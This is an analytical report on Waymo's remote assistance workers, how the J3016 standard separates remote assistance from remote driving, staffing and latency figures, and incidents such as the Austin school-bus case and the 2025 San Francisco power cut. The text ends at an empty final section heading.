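# Waymo's remote assistance staff and the dispute over how autonomous its robotaxis are

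## What do Waymo's remote assistants do, and is it driving?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in six American cities, revealed at a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of the people who advise its cars from remote centres work in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey had questioned the company's safety chief on the point, and his office later put the disclosure on record. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) reports that Markey called it "completely unacceptable". Engineers had argued for years over whether these remote staff are, in some sense, driving, and the question now became a public one.

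Waymo's taxis have no human driver on board. An automated driving system, meaning hardware and software, drives them, and Waymo calls its version the Waymo Driver. Engineers call the work of driving the dynamic driving task. The terms "automated driving system" and "dynamic driving task" come from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International that sorts vehicles into levels of automation from 0 to 5. A technically equivalent text, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), includes in the task everything that operating a vehicle in traffic requires from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing a trip's destination and waypoints. Waymo's cars count as Level 4, which means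 that within set places and conditions the system must perform the whole task, and must also bring the car to a safe stop if something fails, without relying on a person. If a remote assistant performs any part of the task when responding to a car's request for help, Waymo's description of its cars would be in doubt.

### One request, step by step

Waymo's explainer *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the software can't determine which lane they close. "Fleet response" was the company's earlier name for remote assistance. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the remote assistance procedure more fully in a letter to Markey dated 17 February 2026.

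When the driving system sends a question, Waymo's software matches it with a free remote assistant from a common pool who has trained and passed a test for that type of request. Each assistant's account opens only the tools they are certified to use. The assistant sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the feeds to see how the scene arose. The assistant then answers, for instance, that the cones close the right lane. The wait for an answer averages "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant needs to look and think.

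During those seconds, the system keeps driving the car, steering, braking and interpreting the scene. In the vast majority of cases, McNamara writes, it resolves the problem itself before anyone replies. If an answer does arrive, the system checks it against current conditions and uses or rejects it, and the assistant returns to the pool. Sometimes neither the software nor the advice gets the car moving again, and it stays stopped until the scene changes or a roadside crew comes to drive it away manually.

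The car initiates every request, so nobody in the remote centre is watching for mistakes. If the system misreads a scene but is fully confident in its reading, it won't send a request, and no remote assistant will step in. The system also sends requests in ambiguous scenes that it could confidently have handled alone, so the number of requests doesn't measure how often it fails.

Two videos in the 2024 explainer show how remote assistance works. In one, a car has to get past an active emergency vehicle, and a remote assistant looks at the scene and supplies extra context. In the other, a car on a narrow, blocked street has to make room for a truck by using a private driveway, where the system does not normally drive. A remote assistant proposes a path. The car waits at first because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that path, then reverses to make space once the road is clear. The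 assistant then proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. The assistant supplied the plan, including the exception to the usual restriction on driveways, while the software controlled the timing and kept clear of the cyclist. Waymo chose this example, and the safeguard worked in it.

### From a dirty seat to a proposed path

For the simplest requests, a remote assistant looks into the cabin to check whether it is empty or clean enough for the next rider. Questions about the road with a few possible answers, like the one about the cones, require more judgement. A remote assistant can also mark a lane as closed, which indirectly changes the car's route, or request a particular lane. In the most complex scenes, the assistant proposes a path for the car to follow. Waymo says the system evaluates all such input and stays in control of the driving. McNamara adds that engineers confirm in every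 software release that the system refuses unsafe paths as designed.

The Event Response Team, Waymo's most senior remote assistants, handles collisions, police and towing. Its members all work in the United States. They speak with officers and riders, arrange for tow trucks, and collect the photographs, police reports and sensor logs that regulators require after a crash. A taxi driver would do much of this after an accident, but little of it is driving in the narrow sense. In Austin, Texas, a police officer needed a Waymo car out of the way during the disorder around a shooting. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), the officer got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, then needed nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to disengage the automated system. The officer, not a remote assistant, then drove the car into a parking garage.

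The team does have one tool for moving a car remotely. Waymo built it for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road while still partly in the traffic lane. A specially trained team member can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. As of February 2026, McNamara wrote, nobody had used the tool outside training.

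### What the standards count as driving

McNamara's letter refers Markey to two sections of J3016 for the difference between assisting and driving. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) reports that section 3.23 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information by a person elsewhere, so that a trip can continue when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage. The system performs the dynamic driving task throughout, and the person does not have to respond in real time.

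Section 3.24 of the standard defines remote driving as a person elsewhere performing, in real time, "part or all" of the driving task, or of the fallback when the system fails. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, reproduces the definition and the standard's notes. According to one note directly relevant to Waymo, a remote driver performs or completes the detection of objects and events and has the authority to overrule the automated system on steering and speed.

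The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE's family of organisations, drew the same line in a best practice published in November 2023. In the abstract, AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". The body goes further, stating in a sentence critics often cite that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (dynamic driving task). Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, "led the charge" to write these definitions. The companies whose work the document classifies therefore played a large part in writing the classification, which is common in engineering standards but relevant when one of those companies cites it.

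Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants provide advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". Most of what the company describes meets the J3016 definition of assistance, because the requests are event-driven and the answers are information or proposals. Unlike in remote driving, the car can overrule the person, and the person cannot overrule the car except with the 2 mph tool. An interview about J3016 in SAE's magazine, *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021), supports this reading with an example. If a car needs to pass an obstacle, sending it instructions for a manoeuvre that it carries out itself is remote assistance, and the car remains Level 4.

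The word "part" is hard to apply because J3016 includes classifying objects and events and planning manoeuvres in the driving task, yet its examples of remote assistance include classifying objects and providing pathways. Bogdoll and colleagues noted this conflict in a footnote. They pointed out that a remote assistant may classify an object, but that passing the result to the system means supplying something the system is supposed to do itself. They called the proper category unclear but put such arrangements under Levels 4 and 5. They described Waymo's service as strategic input, such as waypoints, which would fall outside the driving task. That description fits a detour around a closed street, but it fits a path through a driveway and around a truck much less well, because providing that path looks like planning a manoeuvre.

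International regulators have struggled with the same point. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal within the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules, would replace a passage about a working group's failure to agree on definitions. Under the new wording, a system may need human support for tactical functions "while continuing to perform the entire dynamic driving task". J3016 counts tactical functions as part of that task, so under the proposal, a person can support part of driving without performing it, which is also the interpretation Waymo needs.

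The 2 mph tool is harder to classify as assistance. A person who decides to move a stopped car at a fixed speed and steering angle comes close to controlling its steering and acceleration in real time. McNamara describes this as prompting the car, and in the same answer denies that anyone at Waymo can start driving a car remotely. He does not say whether the software can refuse the prompt. If it cannot, the tool meets the definition of remote driving in section 3.24, even if it is slow and rarely used. McNamara's denial would then be wrong, although Waymo's statement that it has not used remote driving would still be true for public roads as of that date.

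### "In charge" of driving, or doing it

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, thinks the definitions miss the point. Waymo told the senators that the car is always "in charge" of the driving task. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects that the car can be in charge of the task while somebody else performs part of it. A remote assistant who tells the car what colour a traffic light is, for example, has done part of the task for it. Waymo also described the assistant's information as one additional input. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also an input, since in a modern car its signal is one of many that a computer uses to work out how much power to send to the wheels.

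Koopman develops the point with a thought experiment in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*. A shuttle follows a fixed track, so the only decision left is whether to stop or go at traffic lights. Someone on board who presses the accelerator at a red light is plainly a driver. Nothing important changes if that person moves to a remote centre with a video feed, or if two buttons marked "stop" and "go" then replace the pedals. In the next step, the software handles the lights it can read and connects the person only when it is unsure, displaying a question about whether the light is green or red. The button presses then go to a machine-learning model that has learned to move off when someone presses "go". Finally, the job title changes to "remote assistant" while the machinery stays the same. Koopman finds no step at which the person stopped being a driver.

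This kind of argument shows that the line is hard to draw, but not that the two ends are the same. One of his steps also matters more than it appears to. He stipulates that the trained model is "essentially guaranteed" to move the shuttle when the person presses "go", which removes the model's ability to refuse, and Waymo's case depends on that ability.

The reply to critics relies mainly on that power. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, says the car compares the advice with what its own sensors detect. If a remote assistant tells it that the left lane is open, the car checks that lane for obstacles, and if the advice doesn't match what it detects, it can ask again or stay where it is. Miller likens the assistant to an air traffic controller, who guides aircraft without flying them, and notes that taxi drivers also radio their dispatchers when they are unsure. *The Autopian*,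 a car magazine, argued similarly in *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* and called the alarm about the human role unhelpful.

The car's ability to refuse advice is a better safeguard against some mistakes than others. The car can check a proposed path, because its sensors will detect a cyclist or a wall whatever the assistant has suggested. But if it asks what colour a traffic light is, it does so because it could not tell, so it has little to check the answer against. In January 2024 a Waymo car entered a San Francisco junction on red after a remote assistant had told it that the light was green. Koopman treats this case as decisive in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*. Wrong advice later played a part when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. In such cases the software still steered and could still have braked for an obstacle, but the person in effect decided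 that the car should go. Markey had asked how often human input alters a car's driving plan. That figure would help considerably to show how much these answers matter, but Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

Koopman's stronger suggestion, that a Waymo car might drop to Level 2 for some tens of seconds while it waits for help, is less persuasive. At Level 2 a human driver supervises the system continuously and must step in unasked. Waymo's remote assistants do neither, and they have no brake. Koopman has since set the SAE levels aside. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, he calls "driver or assistant" the wrong question and proposes six roles instead. Among them are the operator, who controls the vehicle continuously, the supervisor, who watches and intervenes, and the "decider", who makes a decision when the machine requests one. Most of Waymo's remote assistance fits the decider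 role, while the Event Response Team does what he calls incident response. A decider is not driving in the ordinary sense but can cause a crash by deciding carelessly, and Koopman wants the law to recognise a duty of care in the role.

This describes the work better than either "driver" or "phone-a-friend", the comparison Waymo used in 2024. It also shows how much of the dispute is about liability. J3016 assigns levels by the roles the designer intends for the person and the machine, which may differ from what each does on a given day. A driver who ignores the road is still the driver under the standard. A company can therefore be right that its remote assistants are not remote drivers under J3016, but that does not show that their mistakes are harmless or that nobody should be held responsible for them.

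### The 2025 audit

One outside audit supports Waymo's position. In November 2025 the company announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm, had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors reviewed training and working practices and spent several days at one of the remote centres. According to Waymo (2025), they confirmed that the programme's policies and practices adhere to the AVSC best practice of 2023. McNamara adds in the letter that they examined cybersecurity and whether the staff's activities met the definition of remote assistance "as compared to remote driving".

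The audit has some value because outsiders watched the work and found that it matched the category in which Waymo places it. But they took that category from the best practice, so their audit cannot show that the best practice draws the line in the right place. If the best practice is wrong to treat answers about traffic lights as no part of a safety-critical function, a programme could conform fully and carry the same risk. Koopman makes roughly this complaint in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, where he says the document "needs a lot of work" on practical safety. When the document was new, he called it useful and timely in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, on the understanding that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation.

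Following a process also doesn't show how often remote assistants answer wrongly, or how often the car catches the error, and Waymo's announcement gives no figures for either. The auditors had a fairly loose standard for judging training, since the 2023 document only "makes suggestions on training to be considered". The consortium issued fuller guidance on the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants, AVSC (2026), on 25 August 2026, nine months after Waymo announced the audit result.

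## How many remote assistants are there, where are they, and how much do they do?

Waymo kept the size of its remote assistance staff confidential until 17 February 2026, when McNamara's letter to Markey and a company blog post gave the first figures. About 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. Waymo put its fleet at 3,000 vehicles, which drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* called the staffing figure an "important clue" to how often the cars request help.

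Those 70 people are on duty at one time, so the total staff must be larger. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or roughly 300 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, sickness or training.

Waymo's remote assistants work in four centres, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in different cities in the Philippines. About half of them are in the United States and half in the Philippines. McNamara writes that if one centre has an outage, its work passes automatically to another.

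The fleet has grown since then. Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported about 4,000 vehicles in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reported more than half a million paid rides a week. On 30 November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported recalls of 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. These reports did not include a new staff count. At February's ratio, 4,488 vehicles would require about 105 assistants on duty. If there are still 70 on duty, there are now about 64 vehicles per assistant. The calculations below therefore describe February 2026 only.

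### What 70 people can and cannot do

If Waymo's cars average 15 to 25 mph, including stops, each of the 70 assistants on duty would have about 14 to 23 moving cars. Waymo doesn't publish the average speed, but that range is a reasonable assumption for a mostly urban service. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour, which would require about 950 cars moving at once at 25 mph, or about 1,600 at 15 mph. Dividing all 3,000 vehicles by 70 assistants gives about 43 each, but this overstates the load because many cars are parked, charging or being cleaned at any moment.

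On the same figures, seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 42 million seconds of attention a week, or 10.6 seconds per mile and 106 seconds per ride. Each ride accounts for about ten miles of driving because the cars also travel empty between passengers. At the assumed speeds, a mile takes 144 to 240 seconds, so the staff could attend to at most 4 to 7 per cent of the driving. This maximum assumes that nobody takes a break, that nobody on the Event Response Team is busy arranging a tow truck, and that requests arrive evenly through the day and night.

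Waymo therefore has too few remote assistants to drive its fleet continuously. Futurism, a technology news site, noted that the earlier secrecy had let theories spread online that the fleet was not autonomous at all. Those theories are wrong, given these figures. Stumpf wrote in October that Waymo needs teleoperators to steer cars out of traffic jams, which contradicts McNamara's letter. The figures alone can't settle who is right, because they don't rule out occasional remote driving.

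The figures also do not show that the cars rarely need advice. If each request takes 20 seconds of an assistant's attention and assistants are busy half the time, 70 people could answer one request about every four miles, or between two and three per ride. The same staffing is also consistent with cars seldom requesting help and most of the assistants waiting.

### The missing request rate

Choosing between those possibilities requires knowing how often the cars request help. McNamara says Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day and uses the data to plan its staffing. But Waymo declined to give Markey the rate, as did the other six companies he asked.

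McNamara argues that the raw count is "not material to understanding the performance" of the driving system. He says software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile, so requests grow more slowly than mileage. He also says the car resolves some requests before anyone answers.

Those unanswered requests are a reason to publish a better number, which is how often assistants give advice that the car then follows. Waymo withheld a similar figure, on changed driving plans, from Markey. The falling request rate is harder to assess because the starting rate is unknown, and cars could still request help often even after a large drop. McNamara also says that disclosure would give competitors "deep insights into Waymo's internal engineering progress". If rivals could learn that much from the data, regulators could too, so it is difficult to call the request rate immaterial.

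Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed Waymo's data from the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's robotaxi regulator. The cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 per 100 rides and 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or roughly one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same in the second quarter, although rides fell by 3 per cent and mileage rose by 18 per cent. Hubbard infers that the need for help grows with miles driven, including miles without passengers. Two quarters of data from one state are too little to test Waymo's claim that the rate is falling, but they do not show a fall.

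These stops are probably only a small part of the work. If the whole fleet had stopped for help at California's rate in February, each assistant on duty would have handled one stop every 36 minutes. Waymo says a typical exchange lasts seconds, so stops alone would have left the staff with almost nothing to do. Some of the spare capacity must be for surges, such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, and some assistants spend much longer on collisions. The count of stops may also leave out requests that cars send while still moving, so 4.9 per 1,000 miles is safer to treat as a minimum for requests than as the full rate.

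Staffing figures for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, became public in 2023, before its service ended. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that Cruise had 1.5 workers for each car and that they stepped in every 2 to 5 kilometres. It relies on earlier press reports, so the distance is best treated as approximate. The staffing ratio can't be compared directly with Waymo's because it presumably covers a wider workforce across all shifts. If 1.5 people had been working for every car at the same time, Cruise would have needed more labour than an ordinary taxi firm.

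If Waymo's cars had asked for help every 2 to 5 kilometres in February, its 70 assistants would have had 13 to 33 seconds for each request. That would have been tight but not obviously impossible. So although Waymo has far fewer assistants per car than Cruise had, that alone does not prove that its cars ask for help less often.

### The staff in the Philippines

Waymo hires its overseas assistants through outside vendors, which McNamara does not name. The vendors' supervisors help the assistants in real time and check their work, and Waymo's own managers oversee the arrangement. Each assistant must have a clean driving record and a driving licence that the Philippine Land Transportation Office recognises. They also need English at level B2 (usually called upper intermediate) or above on the Common European Framework.

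Applicants in both countries must also have at least five years without driving offences and pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Every three months, Waymo randomly tests 45 per cent of assistants for drugs and alcohol.

Training consists of lectures on the driving system, watching experienced assistants, simulations built from recordings of real events, and supervised work on the live tools. Assistants must recertify every six months. Waymo measures their accuracy and handling time. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification at once and must retrain before returning to live work. These rules are strict, but measuring speed could push assistants to answer unclear questions too quickly.

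Typical shifts last nine hours, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. or 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Assistants who feel tired can log out, and the software reassigns their work. Some of the other companies that answered Markey set firmer limits. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's remote assistants, by contrast, work 12-hour shifts.

McNamara gives no pay figures, and press coverage of Waymo's labour practices has focused on other subjects. Guillaud, for instance, discusses an interview with a worker who looks after the cars between trips at a San Francisco depot. Aurora and Tesla told Markey that their remote assistants are direct employees, and Interiano adds that Aurora's are eligible for bonuses, shares and benefits. Without pay figures, nobody outside Waymo can say how much it saves by using vendors abroad.

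### Licences, law, security and jobs

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants overseas. Senator Edward J. Markey's office objects in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that these assistants need no US driving licence, although they influence cars on US roads and the rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules, that they never drive the cars, and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex emergencies.

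The reply is reasonable if the training is good, since someone can learn when to stop for an American school bus without holding an American licence. Even Motional, which otherwise uses only assistants with US licences, makes an exception for a few people who can't get one because of a physical disability. But a licence shows that a public authority has tested the holder, whereas Waymo and its vendors run the training themselves. The objection is also stronger if Koopman is right that remote assistance can amount to driving, because a US licence would then be more than a sensible precaution.

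Markey's office also warns that foreign law may govern the overseas centres instead of US rules on cybersecurity and data protection. CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026) lists accountability among the concerns the disclosure raised in Washington. McNamara mainly addresses supervision rather than law, saying that Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car and regularly audits the logs. American investigators could presumably demand those logs, but they would find it harder to compel a vendor's employee in the Philippines to give evidence after a crash.

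Markey also warned that hostile actors could physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", as quoted in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). McNamara replied that assistants log in with hardware security keys or similar devices and that Waymo encrypts the connection to the car. Staff may not bring personal devices onto the operations floor. The car can also reject guidance it assesses as unsafe.

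The overseas staff can't steer or brake the cars and don't use the 2 mph tool, so "driver-like control" overstates what an intruder would get. An intruder with working accounts might still be able to give many cars bad advice at once, or watch their camera feeds. The same risks would exist at a centre in Arizona, so the case against using centres in the Philippines depends on whether they are easier to attack. Neither side has published evidence on that.

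NDTV reports that Markey also objected to the offshoring of jobs. Waymo replies that its remote assistants are few compared with the mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and other workers it needs in every city it serves. That is probably true, since only 35 of the 70 posts staffed at any moment are abroad, but it doesn't explain why those 35 should be abroad. McNamara says Waymo uses a mix of local and international staff to support a service that runs day and night and is expanding around the world. However, Zoox and Aurora also described centres in more than one place, all in the United States.

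### Latency and the wait for an answer

Distance also affects latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. The table compares these with the figures the other companies gave Markey or his staff.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | not published |
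| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | not published | not published |

McNamara says the route through the network matters much more than physical distance, and points out that the Arizona and Michigan centres have the same latency although they are over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that the overseas latency is two-thirds higher, which undermines the argument. The Philippine centres do have higher latency, but Motional's signals take longer to reach an assistant in Las Vegas than Waymo's take to reach the Philippines.

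Markey's office also cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A remote driver has to see the car drift, correct it, and see the result. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, half a second passes before a correction shows on the screen, and by then the driver may have turned the wheel too far. Remote assistants don't have this problem, because the car keeps steering and braking itself while it waits for them. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance.

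Its remaining concern is that a car might need advice to escape immediate danger, when even a fraction of a second's delay would matter. McNamara says Waymo did not design remote assistance for avoiding collisions, which the car must do alone. If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to pull over by itself.

When a remote assistant advises a car, the time the assistant takes to look and think matters far more than the time the signal takes to travel. At 25 mph, a car covers less than 4 feet in the extra 100 milliseconds that a signal needs from the Philippines. If the assistant takes five seconds to answer, a car at that speed covers more than 180 feet. A traffic light can change in that time, or a pedestrian can step off the kerb, so advice that was right when the assistant looked at the picture can be wrong when the car acts on it. The longest waits matter most when a car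 has stopped in a live traffic lane, but Waymo did not provide the worst-case wait, which Markey had requested along with the average.

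## What has happened when remote help was wrong or late?

In January 2026, a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas. A month earlier, during a power cut in San Francisco, cars stood still at dark traffic lights because remote assistants answered too slowly. In other cases, advice was not enough, and someone had to get into the car and drive it away.

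### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, gives the fullest account of the Austin case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

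The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane next to the Waymo, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB does not explain why the assistant answered "No." The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the answer could have applied to either part. Four cars had also just driven past the bus, which might have suggested to someone watching that it was not loading. Both explanations are guesses. The board calls its account preliminary and has apparently not yet published a probable cause.

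The car had correctly stopped for the bus, but the human's answer of "No" led it to drive on. The car can reject advice but did not do so here. A check for obstacles can expose an unsafe path, but it would not have caught the wrong answer if the road ahead was clear. The car's own view of the bus had been enough to make it stop, but the NTSB has not reported how the software weighed that view against the "No".

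In a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, Waymo argued that its cars were still monitoring for children during earlier school bus incidents. The same argument could be made about the Austin incident, but this safeguard is limited because a child can step out from in front of a bus, where neither drivers nor sensors can see them. Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old girl who had come out from between two vehicles. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, according to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

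The assistant who answered "No" worked in the United States, at a centre with the shorter latency, and was presumably familiar with American school buses, so moving all the work to the United States would not prevent this kind of error. One mistake is not enough evidence to tell whether staff in Michigan err more or less often than staff in the Philippines.

### Other incidents, and what caused them

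Waymo cars had been passing school buses in Austin for months before that, and Waymo traced the earlier incidents to its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly identify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

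Waymo identified 12 traffic citations related to this fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025. It installed a correction in the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and formally recalled 3,067 of them in December. Waymo does not mention remote assistance in its explanation. The software in these cars ended the wait on its own, whereas the car on East Oltorf Street sent a question to a person, who answered it wrongly.

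Shepardson reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 violations by the time of the recall, more than the other count of 12. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure its cars would obey the law, and Waymo refused. The NTSB also knows of an incident on 14 January 2026 involving a bus on a special-needs route, but has not said whether a remote assistant took part.

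In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

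NHTSA wants to find out what caused the later incidents. Wrong answers from remote assistants are one possible cause, and correcting how a car judges whether it is blocking a bus would not prevent those. But the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and investigators have publicly described a wrong answer only in the January case.

The evidence is weaker for the case that Koopman treats as decisive, in which a Waymo car set off at a red light in San Francisco in January 2024. Waymo's crash report, published by NHTSA (2024), confirms that the car started to move on red, then detected a moped on the cross street and braked to a stop. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car without touching it. The report does not mention a remote assistant, so the claim that one told the car the light was green depends on other accounts. If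 that claim is right, the case resembles the one in Austin.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to cross, then waits for the answer. Waymo says this caused no notable trouble in the first hours of the power outage. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars stayed stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or return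 them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

California's regulator counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stops for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area during those eleven hours, or nearly two per vehicle. Since each lasted at least two minutes, the cars were stopped for at least 53 hours in total. The total could be much higher, but Waymo did not provide the durations the commission had asked for.

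Waymo cautions that the total does not measure its effect on traffic. Some of the cars had stopped for other reasons, such as erratic drivers, a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. Waymo adds that it can't be certain a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop.

Both points are reasonable, but ordinary stops cannot account for most of the total. At Hubbard's later rate for California, roughly one remote assistance stop every 200 miles, the 829 cars would have had to drive nearly 400 miles each to produce 1,593 stops. That means averaging about 35 mph for eleven hours without a break, in a city with its traffic lights out. The two measures may differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. Some of the stops that Waymo attributes to traffic may also have begun with a car waiting for advice. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated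 driving, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis.

In over 96 per cent of the stoppage events, the car eventually continued "driving fully autonomously". This means that nobody had to come and fetch the car, but many of those cars may have moved only after a remote assistant answered. The figure also does not distinguish a car that waited two minutes from one that waited forty.

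The cars handled most of the dark traffic lights. In a blog post that Smith quotes, Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark light, there would have been fewer than one stoppage for every four crossings.

### Why the cars waited

McNamara told Markey that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves its question before anyone replies. That statement covers all requests, including those a car sends while it keeps moving. However, Waymo designed its cars to wait for an answer when they ask for confirmation of a dark traffic light, and some did wait. Such requests are presumably rare on an ordinary day, but a power cut produces them all over a city at once, so an average over ordinary days is a poor guide to a day like 20 December.

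The reason the staff fell so far behind is less clear. If Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty, the number it reported for February, and each request took 20 seconds, they could have answered 12,600 requests an hour, or about 15 for each of the 829 cars. It seems unlikely that the cars sent requests about dark traffic lights that often. Some of the assistants must have been busy with other cities, and only those certified for this type of request could answer it. A crowded junction with its lights out may also take much longer than 20 seconds to assess.

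Another possibility is that the queue worked badly. Smith wrote within days of the power cut that the industry often lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that a poor system can make delays compound. If one robotaxi is blocking three others, an assistant needs to free that one first, which is difficult when the software treats every car as a separate case. Smith also considered whether the wireless network had failed or the cars had rejected the advice they got. Waymo's account of a backlog makes those two explanations less likely, though it doesn't exclude them for individual cars.

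Smith also connects the power cut to the levels of automation. Level 4 requires a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, and Smith has argued for years that J3016 should set a minimum for how safe that stop has to be. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably only Level 3, meaning that the system drives but may rely on a person to take over on request.

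This case for Level 3 is a more persuasive challenge to Waymo's Level 4 label than Koopman's suggestion of Level 2, because it rests on what the cars visibly did. However, a Level 3 system hands the driving to a person, and the remote assistants in San Francisco never took it over. The cars remained in control but could not decide to go. The current levels do not describe that state well, which is a reason to take up Smith's proposal.

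Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so it can react sooner than it did in December, when almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. It can also now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

Marking an area looks like the better remedy, because one decision can replace many separate questions. But it only helps with power cuts. An earthquake or a large evacuation could confuse hundreds of cars in some other way and create a new backlog. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. That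 is hard to accept, because Waymo had just had to redesign part of its response.

### When someone has to drive the car away

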